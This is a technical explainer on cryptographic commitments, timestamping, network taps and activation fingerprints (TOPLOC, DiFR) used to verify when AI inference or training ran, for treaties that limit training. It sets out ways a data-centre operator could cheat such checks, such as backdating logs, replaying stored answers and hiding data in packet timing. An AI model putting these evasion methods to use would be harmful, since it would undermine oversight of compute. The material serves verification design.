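# Cryptographic commitments and challenge-response protocols for proving when a machine-learning workload ran

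## What it takes to prove when a computation ran

Proving when a computation ran means giving someone who distrusts a computer's operator good evidence of when that computer did a particular piece of work. Machine-learning work is mostly either inference, in which a finished model answers requests, or training, in which the computer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Both run on the same specialised chips. The methods for proving when either one ran come largely from digital time-stamping, which cryptographers devised around 1990 for ordinary documents, and from protocols that let one computer check the state of another.

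The prover runs the hardware and makes claims about what it computed and when. The verifier checks those claims and takes none of them on trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take both terms from computer security, where they date back to a 1985 paper. Their prover may be a company or a government, and their verifier may be a government body or a third party. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that under some agreements between rival states, each state would be both prover and verifier, demonstrating its own compliance while checking the other's.

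The clearest use for such proof is an agreement that lets existing models run and restricts the training of new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft of one. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications in a computation), requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and lets countries keep using existing models as long as inspectors can monitor the chips. Its checks include declarations by the operator of what the chips did, and reruns of some declared workloads to test those declarations.

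Time matters because the limits apply to total operations, and a total is a rate multiplied by hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen thousand of them would need about ten minutes and seventeen and a half hours, respectively, if the work divided evenly. A large data centre would therefore have time for a forbidden training run if it could pass off those seventeen and a half hours as serving customers. Even if every entry in its log of customer requests were genuine, the log would not expose the training if nobody could tell when each request ran.

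No such agreement is in force, but there is demand for the tools. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the matter. The first sample claim it lists is that a given set of chips is running only inference and no training. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn their goals into concrete claims of this sort. A smaller version of the problem already exists in commerce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that a customer who rents a large model in the cloud has no guarantee that the intended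 model produced the response.

The prover could settle many doubts by handing over its weights, its customers' requests and its source code, but no prover will do that. Harack and colleagues treat this tension between transparency and security as the central political obstacle for some agreements. It has created interest in methods that let the prover commit to a record immediately without disclosing any of it, then reveal small parts later.

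### Eight seconds in a data centre

Suppose a request enters a data centre at 14:00:00 and an answer leaves at 14:00:08. The prover claims that a named model permitted by the agreement produced the answer on the chips in that building during those eight seconds.

A language model processes the request as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these through its layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes on the result. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

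Most language models also use attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the closer a key matches, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the result. Existing keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the serving software stores them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

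By 14:00:08 the chips have produced many numbers besides the answer, and those numbers are useful as evidence. Two different models may well give the same short answer, but they are very unlikely to reach it through the same activations. The protocol in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore has the provider record and hash activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers for every request.

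### Hashes, commitments and nonces

A hash function turns a sequence of bytes of any length into a fixed-length block of what Garfinkel (2020) calls "seemingly random bits". The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a one-word file or a terabyte of logs. Changing one letter of the input produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. If the hash function is sound, nobody can, in practice, find two different inputs with the same hash.

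This makes a hash usable as a commitment. At 14:00:08 the prover hashes its record of the request, the answer and some of the activations, and sends the verifier the 32-byte hash. Weeks later, the verifier may ask the prover to open the commitment by producing the record. Someone then hashes the record again and checks whether the result matches the original hash. This can happen without the verifier seeing the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the hashes from network taps (devices that copy the traffic on a data link) and sending the plaintext to a separate secure facility, which would run the checks without showing it to the verifier.

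If the data is short or predictable, a verifier can guess it and check the guess against the hash, for example by hashing the word "yes" and comparing. To prevent this, the prover mixes a secret random string into the record before hashing it, and reveals the string only when opening the commitment. A more basic limit, which has no such remedy, is that a prover can commit to an invented log as easily as to a true one. The commitment only stops the prover from changing the log later.

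A nonce is a random number used only once. If the verifier generates a nonce and keeps it secret until a chosen moment, it can serve as a fresh challenge. Nobody else could have known the nonce before then, so any result that depends on it must have been computed after its release.

### Five claims about time

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) give two rules for dating a document. To show that it was created after a given moment, one has to report events that nobody could have predicted. To show that it was created before a given moment, one has to cause an event, based on the document, that other people can observe. A photograph of a hostage holding the day's newspaper applies the first rule, and a scientist who prints the hash of a manuscript in a newspaper applies the second.

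A computation is harder to date than a document because it has both a start time *s* and a finish time *f*, and because the machine may have had spare capacity. "Proving when it ran" may therefore mean any of five things.

| Claim | In symbols | In the example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data existed by time *t* (latest-time bound) | *f* ≤ *t* | The answer existed by 14:00:08 | A commitment, and a record of its arrival that the prover cannot backdate |
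| The computation began after time *t* (earliest-time bound) | *s* ≥ *t* | The model started on the answer no earlier than 14:00:00 | A fresh challenge released at *t*, on which the computation itself depends |
| The computation lay between two times | *t*₀ ≤ *s* and *f* ≤ *t*₁ | All the work on the answer fell within the eight seconds | A fresh challenge at the start and a timestamped commitment at the end, both tied to the same computation |
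| The computation took at least, or at most, so long | *f* − *s* ≥ *a*, or *f* − *s* ≤ *b* | The work took at least six seconds, or at most eight | For "at most", a time window; for "at least", a limit on the speed of any machine the prover could use |
| The hardware did nothing else meanwhile (completeness) | No other work from *t*₀ to *t*₁ | The chips did no training during the eight seconds | An account of the hardware's whole capacity |

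A timestamped commitment supports only the latest-time bound. The hash that reaches the verifier at 14:00:08 would be just as valid if the answer were a week old. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) makes the same point about proofs of computing work, noting that a server's timestamp shows when a result was published but not when anyone began to compute it. The publication date is also only as reliable as the clock and the people who keep the record, since a witness who colludes with the prover can backdate a receipt.

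A challenge sets an earliest possible time only for the parts of a computation that depend on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has addressed this issue in its work on remote attestation, in which a device reports its own state to a distant checker. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a procedure in which the checker sends a nonce and the device signs it together with its report. The checker keeps the time, so the device doesn't need a trusted clock. The signature shows that the device signed the report after the checker generated the nonce, but the values in the report may be far older. For example, the device might have saved them when it started up and kept them until it had a network connection and could receive a nonce.

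The same problem would arise in the data centre if the prover attached the verifier's 14:00:00 nonce to an old answer and signed the pair. The signature would prove only that the signing was recent. The nonce can date the model's work only if it goes into the model's input, or into some other step without which the prover cannot obtain the result, because a challenge dates only the work that nobody could do without it.

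A time window also requires that the answer itself depend on the nonce. If the nonce feeds only a trivial calculation, and the prover commits to that calculation together with an old answer, the window dates the trivial calculation but not the answer. If the answer does depend on the nonce, the window also limits how long the computation could have taken, because *f* − *s* cannot exceed *t*₁ − *t*₀. Clock errors and network delay widen the window.

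A pair of timestamps cannot prove that a computation took a minimum time, because a machine may finish in two seconds and hold the answer for another six. A verifiable delay function (VDF) helps because it is a chain of steps that a computer must carry out one after another, with a result that is quick to check. If the chain has *T* steps and the fastest machine available to the prover performs ρ steps per second, the work takes at least *T*/ρ seconds. When Yesmukhanov and Tlessova ran a million steps on an Apple M4 computer, the evaluation took about seven seconds and the check about twelve milliseconds. A machine twice as fast would need about three and a half seconds. The value of ρ is an engineering assumption that cryptography does not supply, and a well-funded prover may have faster hardware than assumed.

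Ordinary inference has no comparable minimum time, even though a model generates its answer token by token. A machine that already has the finished text can run all its tokens through the model in a single pass, which produces the activations and the KV cache much faster than generating the answer again.

The restriction on training depends on a complete account of the computations that were run, which no record of a single computation can provide, however well dated. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared uses of AI chips from ruling out undeclared ones. They divide the second task into accounting for the known data centres and making sure that there are no hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that checks on chip use cover only the chips being monitored.

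### A correct answer with a hash and a timestamp

Suppose the verifier holds a hash that arrived at 14:00:08. The prover opens it, and rerunning the named model on the same request gives exactly the committed answer. This evidence is sound, but the prover's claim that the inspected chips computed the answer in the preceding eight seconds may still be false. An accomplice may have sent the request, using wording agreed with the prover that morning. The named model could then have generated the answer at 10:00 in another building, and a storage server could have sent it out at 14:00:08 while the inspected chips spent those eight seconds on training. The rerun cannot reveal this because the model gives the same answer to that request whenever it is run.

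A request from a real stranger would be harder to prepare for because its wording, like a nonce, is hard to predict. But a verifier who sees only hashes can seldom tell whether a request came from a stranger or an accomplice. If the verifier added its own nonce to the model's input at 14:00:00, and the answer depended on that nonce, the answer could not have been computed at 10:00. The other building could still have computed it after 14:00:00 and passed it along. Even if the approved chips did compute it, they may have needed only two of the eight seconds.

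## Hashing and timestamping the log

An inspector would not want a separate hash for every record a busy data centre produces, so the prover's software condenses the log. It turns each record into bytes, hashes it, combines many hashes into one, links that hash to the previous combined hash, and signs the result. The recipient notes when it arrives. These steps take little computation, and cryptographers have understood them for decades. Deciding who performs each step and whose clock to trust is harder.

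### From a million records to 32 bytes

Serialisation means writing a record as a fixed sequence of bytes. The record of the answer sent at 14:00:08 might contain the request, the answer, the model's name, a few activations and the time on the prover's own clock. Changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash, so the parties need a rule that always turns the same record into the same bytes, with fields in a set order, numbers at a set precision and no optional spaces. An honest prover whose software rounds a number differently a year later will fail to open its commitment.

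Next, the software hashes the bytes *b*ᵢ of record *i* together with a secret random string *r*ᵢ, which stops the verifier from guessing the contents:

*L*ᵢ = H(0 ‖ *r*ᵢ ‖ *b*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. These hashes become the leaves of a Merkle tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s. The software hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. Each step up the tree has the form

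*N* = H(1 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*)

The 0 and the 1 distinguish records from pairs of hashes. Without them, a prover could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as a record.

To open one record, the prover reveals the record, its random string and the sibling hash at each level of the path to the root. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one it already holds. A tree over *n* records needs log₂ *n* sibling hashes. For 2²⁰ records (1,048,576), that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Without the tree, the verifier would have to store every leaf, about 34 megabytes, instead of one 32-byte root.

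### Linking the batches

Suppose the prover closes a batch of records every ten seconds, and *R*ₖ is the root of batch *k*. The software links each root to all the earlier ones by computing a chain value:

*C*ₖ = H(*C*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *k* ‖ *R*ₖ)

If the prover alters a record in batch 40 after the verifier has received *C*₅₀, the root of that batch changes, as does every chain value from *C*₄₀ onwards, so the new *C*₅₀ no longer matches the verifier's copy. Removing or adding a batch has the same effect. Even if some receipts go missing, the arrival of *C*₅₀ shows that all fifty batches existed by then.

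The prover signs each chain value with a private key, so it cannot later deny having issued that value. If it signs two different values for the same *k*, the two signatures together prove that it has kept two versions of the log. Someone has to see both values to detect this, but two inspectors can check by comparing the 32-byte values they received for the same *k*.

The chain also fixes the order in which the prover committed to its records. Nobody can compute *C*₅₀ without *C*₄₉, so *C*₄₉ must have been computed first. But the records in batch 50 may be older than those in batch 49. The prover could compute an answer on Monday, hold it back and put it in Friday's batch, and every hash would still check. The order of commitment matches the order of computation only if the prover committed to everything promptly.

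None of these hashes carries a trustworthy date. The usual remedy is a timestamp authority, a service that receives a hash, adds the time on its own clock, signs the pair and returns it. The IETF published a standard for this exchange, RFC 3161, in 2001. However, the authority can sign any date, so a prover who bribes it or steals its key can put last year's date on a hash made today, and the signature will still look valid.

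*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addressed much of this problem with linked timestamping. The authority includes a hash of earlier certificates in each new one, and later tells each customer who received the next certificate. To backdate a document, a corrupt authority would have to insert a certificate between ones that customers already hold. The hashes in the later certificates would then no longer match, so customers who had kept theirs could provide evidence of the backdating. A 1992 paper by Bayer, Haber and Stornetta added hash trees, so that one published hash could cover many documents.

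Linking protects against a timestamp authority that gives honest dates to everyone except one favoured customer. It does not correct the authority's clock. If the clock runs an hour slow, every certificate has the same error and the chain remains consistent.

### Whose clock counts

The time written inside a record comes from the prover's clock, so it is only a claim. The simplest alternative is for the verifier to note when *C*ₖ arrives. It then knows that the batch existed by that moment, and the prover cannot mislead it without tampering with the verifier's clock. The verifier may still have trouble convincing anyone else of the arrival time. In a dispute between two states, the prover may insist that a hash arrived on time and the verifier that it came an hour late, and each has only its own notes as evidence.

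Outside witnesses can settle such a dispute. Several parties receive every chain value, record the time and sign what they received. Their signed entries form a witness log. If at most *m* out of 2*m* + 1 witnesses lie, the median of all the reported times falls within the range that the honest witnesses reported. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version of this in 1991, in which the hash of the document determines who must sign, so the author cannot choose the witnesses.

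Even with perfect clocks, the bound falls somewhat later than the event. If an answer is ready at time *f* and an honest prover's commitment to it arrives at time *t*, then

*t* − *f* ≤ batch interval + buffering + network delay

With ten-second batches, an answer that narrowly misses one batch waits almost ten seconds for the next, longer than the eight seconds the whole job took in the example. A prover who wants to date single answers has to close its batches more often, which is feasible because hashing takes little compute.

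### Hashing the traffic at the boundary

If the prover's own software writes the log, it can leave things out. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a "secure gateway device" that hashes traffic directly from the cables between a data centre and the outside world, so the prover does not choose which traffic enters the log. The design assumes that guards and inspectors will make sure no other connection exists, and does not solve that problem itself.

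Requests normally reach the building encrypted, and the device sits just behind the front-end server that decrypts them. A prover could hide messages in monitored traffic, for example in the timing of packets, so the device rewrites the spare fields in packet headers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. It also hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. Answers pass through the same device on their way out.

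Neither the prover nor the verifier would trust a chip built by the other, and the design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya and colleagues, does not require them to. The verifier relies on the hashing processor, and a passive optical splitter on the processor's output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover has the original traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and would notice if the processor sent anything else, such as part of a customer's message. The splitter can be as simple as fused glass fibres, with no electronics to tamper with. Cankaya and colleagues say an inspector can check one with a microscope.

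The hashes pass through a second buffer, controlled by the prover, which evens out their timing before they reach the verifier. Another splitter returns a copy of the buffer's output to the verifier's processor, so the verifier can detect any change to the hashes. The prover and verifier then receive the same hashes at practically the same time, and each applies its own timestamp. The two records should agree within a small tolerance, and neither side has to accept the other's clock.

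In another version, described in Cankaya (2026), *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the taps themselves timestamp and sign the hashes. The later system overview removes timestamps from the tap's output because nobody could verify their last digits, which could therefore be used to leak data. It mentions that the taps could sign a running Merkle root. This would help expose a prover that dropped hashes on the way to the verifier, which is a risk because the link begins inside the prover's building. Cankaya leaves open where the verifier's end of the link should be, but suggests a proxy in or near the building.

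The buffers limit how precisely the log can date events. Cankaya and colleagues use a 10-millisecond buffer for the traffic in one example and assume 10 to 100 milliseconds elsewhere, but they give no figure for the buffer that holds the hashes. If that buffer is similar, the log could date an event to within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Some commercial taps timestamp packets to 100 picoseconds, but that precision is of little use once a hash has waited in a buffer for milliseconds. A resolution of a tenth of a second is ample for an answer that takes eight seconds, but far too coarse to tell whether a memory chip responded within microseconds.

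The prover controls the second buffer, so it could also hold hashes back to make traffic look more recent than it was. The latest-time bound would still be true but looser. The verifier could not rely on the log to show that an answer left at 14:00:08 rather than 14:00:02 unless the parties agreed on a maximum delay and the verifier's processor measured the delay.

### How much traffic goes into one hash

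Cankaya and colleagues call the unit of traffic that one hash covers the hashing boundary. It may be a single packet, a group of packets or a time window. Hashing every packet leaves the verifier with an enormous number of hashes but very little to recompute when it checks one. One hash a month would take almost no storage, but the verifier would have to reproduce a month of traffic to check it.

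In one example, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The model produces one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens. The prover has to keep an index of these overlaps. It also cannot open the second answer alone, because reproducing the first hash requires the first answer too.

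How packets are grouped also affects timestamping, because the device cannot finish a hash until the last packet of the group arrives. A large cluster fills a group of 150 packets in under a microsecond, but a link carrying a single answer at one token every 30 milliseconds would need 4.5 seconds. Grouping packets by time window avoids this dependence on traffic, because each window closes on schedule.

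Hashing very small groups of packets endangers customers' privacy because the gateway doesn't add a secret random string to each record. If a hash covers only one token and some predictable packaging, the verifier can identify the token by hashing each of the 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and comparing the results. A chip as fast as a specialised Bitcoin miner, at 200 trillion hashes a second, could make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough to try every possible sequence of three tokens, or every sequence of six if only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 packets together.

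The prover must keep the exact bytes behind every hash for as long as the agreement requires. The gateway hashes only packet contents because operators seldom keep headers for long, and a hash that included a header value can't be reproduced if that value is lost. Cankaya estimates that storing the headers as well would roughly triple the storage. If traffic stays encrypted inside the building, the prover must also keep the session keys so that a checking facility can decrypt the records later. Under the rules in the system overview, a prover that cannot produce the data for a challenged hash fails the challenge, whatever the reason.

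Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit on storage for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging, and gets its own hash. This gives 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year. For each year of logs, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes, and the prover 1,260 petabytes of plaintext. Hard drives for the plaintext would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compressing the data, hashing packets in larger groups and rebuilding the packaging from the tokens would reduce these amounts by orders of magnitude. Hashing 150 packets at a time would alone cut the verifier's storage to about 1.3 petabytes.

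The Merkle tree could reduce storage much further. With 2²⁰ single-packet hashes under each root, the verifier could keep about 190 gigabytes of roots a year instead of 200 petabytes of hashes. At 200 million hashes a second, a tree of that size fills in about five milliseconds, so the timestamps would lose little precision. The prover could rebuild the discarded hashes from the plaintext whenever it had to open one. In a comment on Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a reader also suggests storing only the roots of trees or the ends of chains.

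### What the taps would cost, and how fast they run

Taps at the boundary are cheap because relatively little traffic crosses it. Cankaya estimates that the answers from a 200,000-chip data centre add up to about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were a hundred times greater, about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers could handle it. The materials would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections. It also depends on what else crosses the boundary, such as file transfers and remote administration, which is still an open question.

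Taps on internal links could capture the numbers that chips exchange during training, but Cankaya puts their upfront cost at roughly 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's cost. The links between the AI chips are so fast that the taps would probably have to sample the traffic, since storing all of it would be infeasible. A prover that tried to regenerate the traffic later would have to match every bit. Many of the shortest links use copper, which an optical splitter cannot tap. Some pods of Google's TPU chips contain more than 9,000 processors, so if the taps sat only between pods, an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap.

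The gateway is still a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second. They expect programmable hardware to be much faster, and calculate that twelve hashing circuits on a chip costing about $4,000 could process 410 gigabits a second while using about 13% of the chip's logic. The individual parts have worked well elsewhere. For example, the German stock exchange used 60 similar devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic.

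Amodo Design has tested one part, the speed of hashing, on a 32-core AMD server with artificial traffic over a 400-gigabit link. At the link's maximum rate of 595 million of the smallest packets per second, 64-bit hashes would produce their first accidental collision after about nine seconds on average, so Amodo considers 128 bits the minimum. With packets of 1,500 bytes, the SipHash and AES-GMAC algorithms kept pace with the traffic. BLAKE3 kept pace only with packets of 9,000 bytes, and no algorithm kept pace with the smallest packets. A specialised Nvidia network processor levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second.

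The slower result, for BLAKE3, is more relevant to the gateway. SipHash and AES-GMAC use a secret key, and neither is designed to resist an opponent who knows it. They may suit a log that only the verifier checks, but in the gateway the prover has to recompute every hash and so would need the key. With the key, the prover could construct two different messages with the same AES-GMAC value, commit to one, and later reveal the other. BLAKE3, as Amodo tested it, needs no key and so does not have this weakness. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will probably need custom or programmable chips, since few operators would accept a large server on each of 10,000 links.

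Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test of a larger system, now in preparation, that will run for 18 months on sixteen H100 chips in a government-funded research institute. The equipment will issue signed, hash-chained receipts while the institute's own team tries to defeat it, and the partners have promised to publish the failures too. The receipts will commit to measurements of the network traffic but not to its contents, so they could help show how much data moved and when, but not when a particular answer was generated.

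### The manifest

The verifier cannot tell from a list of dated hashes what each one represents. A single hash may cover part of an answer, part of a file and some administrative traffic. Cankaya therefore has the prover write a manifest that assigns each run of hashes to a declared job. A public version gives the verifier only broad labels, for example that one run of numbered hashes is an answer to a customer and the next is a file download. A private version, which stays inside the prover's facility, adds the tokens and perhaps some evidence from the model's activations.

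In the running example, the public manifest might label ten hashes, which both sides received between 14:00:00 and 14:00:08, as one request and its answer. The private manifest would name the model and give the full text. The verifier can check both manifests by choosing hashes and having a secure facility inside the data centre compare the underlying data with the labels and rerun the declared job.

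The timing of the manifest also matters, because a prover that wrote the labels after learning which hashes the verifier had chosen could tailor its explanation to those few and neglect the rest. The traffic hashes would not prevent this, since they fix only the bytes and not the explanation. A simple precaution would be to hash the manifest at regular intervals and add each hash to the same chain, so that the prover commits to its account of each hour before the verifier asks about it.

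A manifest without gaps still accounts only for traffic that crossed the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps are meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre, and do not directly prevent the work itself. The prover could still train a forbidden model and keep its weights in the building. The hash and the two timestamps would also be the same whether the prover computed an answer on request or prepared it earlier and sent it from storage, unless the request contained something the prover could not have predicted.

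## What to record: outputs, activations or attention keys

How much a commitment can show depends on what the prover records. For a language model's answer, the prover could record the output tokens, the activations inside the model, or the attention keys and values in the KV cache. Tokens take up little space, and an inspector can read them. Activations and cache entries are thousands of times larger and not human-readable, but they are hard to produce without running the declared model on the declared text.

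### What text alone can show

With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token needs 18 bits, so a record of the output takes about three bytes per token before any network packaging. The record also contains what an inspector needs to judge how people used the model. But different models often write the same words. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with compressed copies that stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. Given the same preceding text and the same random numbers, original and copy chose the same next token 92 to 93% of the time. Two runs of the same model with different random numbers agreed on 76 to 85% of tokens.

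Whether a large body of output text reveals which model produced it depends on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only character patterns and separated a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from its compressed copies almost perfectly. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it scored 0.53 for four-bit compression and 0.45 for eight-bit, where 0.5 is guessing. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the serving software and the type of chip from prompts and responses alone. Such methods rely on slight statistical tendencies, which a single answer may be too short to show.

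The text that reaches the customer may also be a small part of the work, because many models generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes CoIn, a method that lets customers who pay for these hidden tokens check the count. The provider builds a hash tree from fingerprints of the tokens, and in tests CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the cheating. An inspector accounting for chip time would also want to check the count, so the prover would have to record the hidden tokens too.

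### Activations and the KV cache

Activations tie a record to particular weights. Anchuri and colleagues draw on earlier research showing that when two models' outputs differ clearly, their activations must differ in at least one layer. They conclude that, for any given input, the second model's weights cannot reproduce many of the first model's activations. The argument is weaker for near copies, such as a compressed version of the same model, because their outputs hardly differ. Experiments are needed to determine how well activations expose such copies.

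The KV cache depends on the weights and the text in a similar way. *Vosti* (2026), a design for a serving engine with machine-checked proofs of its behaviour, defines the correct key and value at position *p* as a function of the weights and the tokens up to *p*. Changing a word early in the prompt therefore changes the entries for every later token. The first layer is an exception. Its keys depend only on the token and its position, because they are computed before attention has mixed in any earlier tokens, so a fingerprint of keys has to come from deeper in the model.

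The cache is large. Take a 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama type with 80 layers and eight key-value heads (parallel units of attention) per layer. For each token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes a number. One token therefore takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

With Llama 3.1-70B, the KV cache for a thousand tokens takes about 328 megabytes, and its SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. The last layer's activations are twenty times smaller than the cache. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that storing these activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes, or 16,384 bytes per token. The KV cache for the same queries would take 134 terabytes.

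| Record | Bytes per token | What determines it | What opening it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | About 3 | Weights, preceding text, sampling settings and random numbers | The answer itself |
| Last layer's activations | 16,384 | Weights of all layers and the text so far | The model's internal state |
| Keys and values of all layers | 327,680 | Most of the weights and the text so far | Internal state from which attackers can recover the text |

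If the 100,000 chips in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate ran this model, the caches the prover had to keep would grow by about 66 terabytes per second.

The cache is also sensitive, because a verifier who received raw keys and values might be able to read customers' messages. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) notes that servers almost always process, transmit and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the service too much. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows that an attacker can recover tokens even from caches that the operator has scrambled.

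### Why an exact hash fails

If the prover hashes the activations, deletes them and later reruns the workload to regenerate them, the rerun will probably give slightly different numbers, and so an unrelated hash.

The cause is rounding. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens when another 1 is added. But adding the two ones together first gives 258. A model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each activation, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000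 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most probable token.

Rounding the activations more coarsely before hashing them does not solve the problem. A value close to a rounding boundary can still round differently in the rerun, and among thousands of values some almost always will. One alternative is to control the software so tightly that the rerun reproduces every bit. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. However, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model can take nearly 15 minutes, according to *From Models to Services*.

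A compact fingerprint avoids both problems. The prover stores a small summary of the activations and commits to its hash. The stored bytes do not change, so they still match the hash when the prover reveals them. The verifier then compares the revealed numbers with those from the rerun, allowing for small differences.

### TOPLOC: the largest activations

Ong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Prime Intellect, published TOPLOC in January 2025. It records only the largest activations, because rounding errors affect small values more. A small value often results from two large ones nearly cancelling out, so it can consist mostly of error. In a test with 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers compared each activation's exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) in the original run with its exponent in the check. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the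 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

The method has four steps:

1. For every 32 new tokens, the serving software finds the 128 largest values in the last layer's activations, and notes their positions.
2. Storing each position in four bytes and each value in two would take 768 bytes. To save space, the software treats the pairs as points on a curve. It picks a number *m* such that all the positions leave different remainders when divided by *m*, then finds the polynomial *P* for which *P*(*i* mod *m*) = *v* for every position *i* and value *v*. Two points determine a straight line, and 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. At two bytes each, the coefficients and *m* take 258 bytes. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so it adds no rounding errors.
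3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the declared model in a single pass, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates *P* at their positions. If a position was also on the prover's list, *P* returns the prover's value. If not, the result is essentially arbitrary.
4. The verifier compares the two sets of values. For bf16, a fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, the verifier compares the mantissas, the digits of the numbers, on a scale from 0 to 127. The fingerprint also fails if they differ by more than 10 on average, or if the median difference exceeds 8.

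The fingerprints take about eight bytes per token, a thousandth of the space of the activations they summarise in Llama 3.1-8B. In Cankaya and colleagues' cluster, they would take about 51 petabytes a year, about 4% of the size of the traffic the prover would have to keep anyway.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on Llama 3.1-8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2-9B. No honest run exceeded the thresholds, even when they changed the chip type, how the chips divided the work, or the software that computed attention. TOPLOC detected every run in which they substituted another model, altered the prompt or changed the numerical precision.

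However, they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in their own experiments, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than a test on fresh data. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million would matter at scale. The cluster would produce about six million fingerprints a second, so checking them all would lead to about six false accusations a second. Karvonen and colleagues add that TOPLOC misses small changes, such as compression of the weights, because it uses one set of thresholds for all models. When they calibrated a separate detector for each model on TOPLOC's data, it found four-bit compression within a few tokens.

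### DiFR: tokens with a shared seed

Activation fingerprints require extra software on the server. DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, November 2025) presents two tests. One of them, Token-DiFR, needs only the output tokens and the seed, which is the number the software used to generate its random choices.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To vary the answers, the serving software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

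*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. A verifier with the seed can generate the same noise. It runs the whole text through the declared model in one pass, works out which token *t̂* should have won at each position, and measures by how much that token beats the token *t** that the prover reported:

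*δ* = *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t**)

Suppose the logits for "yes" and "sure" are 5.0 and 4.6, the noise is 0.2 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so "sure" should win. *δ* is zero if the prover reported "sure" and 0.3 if it reported "yes", which is more than a rounding error would normally explain. The verifier caps extreme values and averages *δ* over many tokens.

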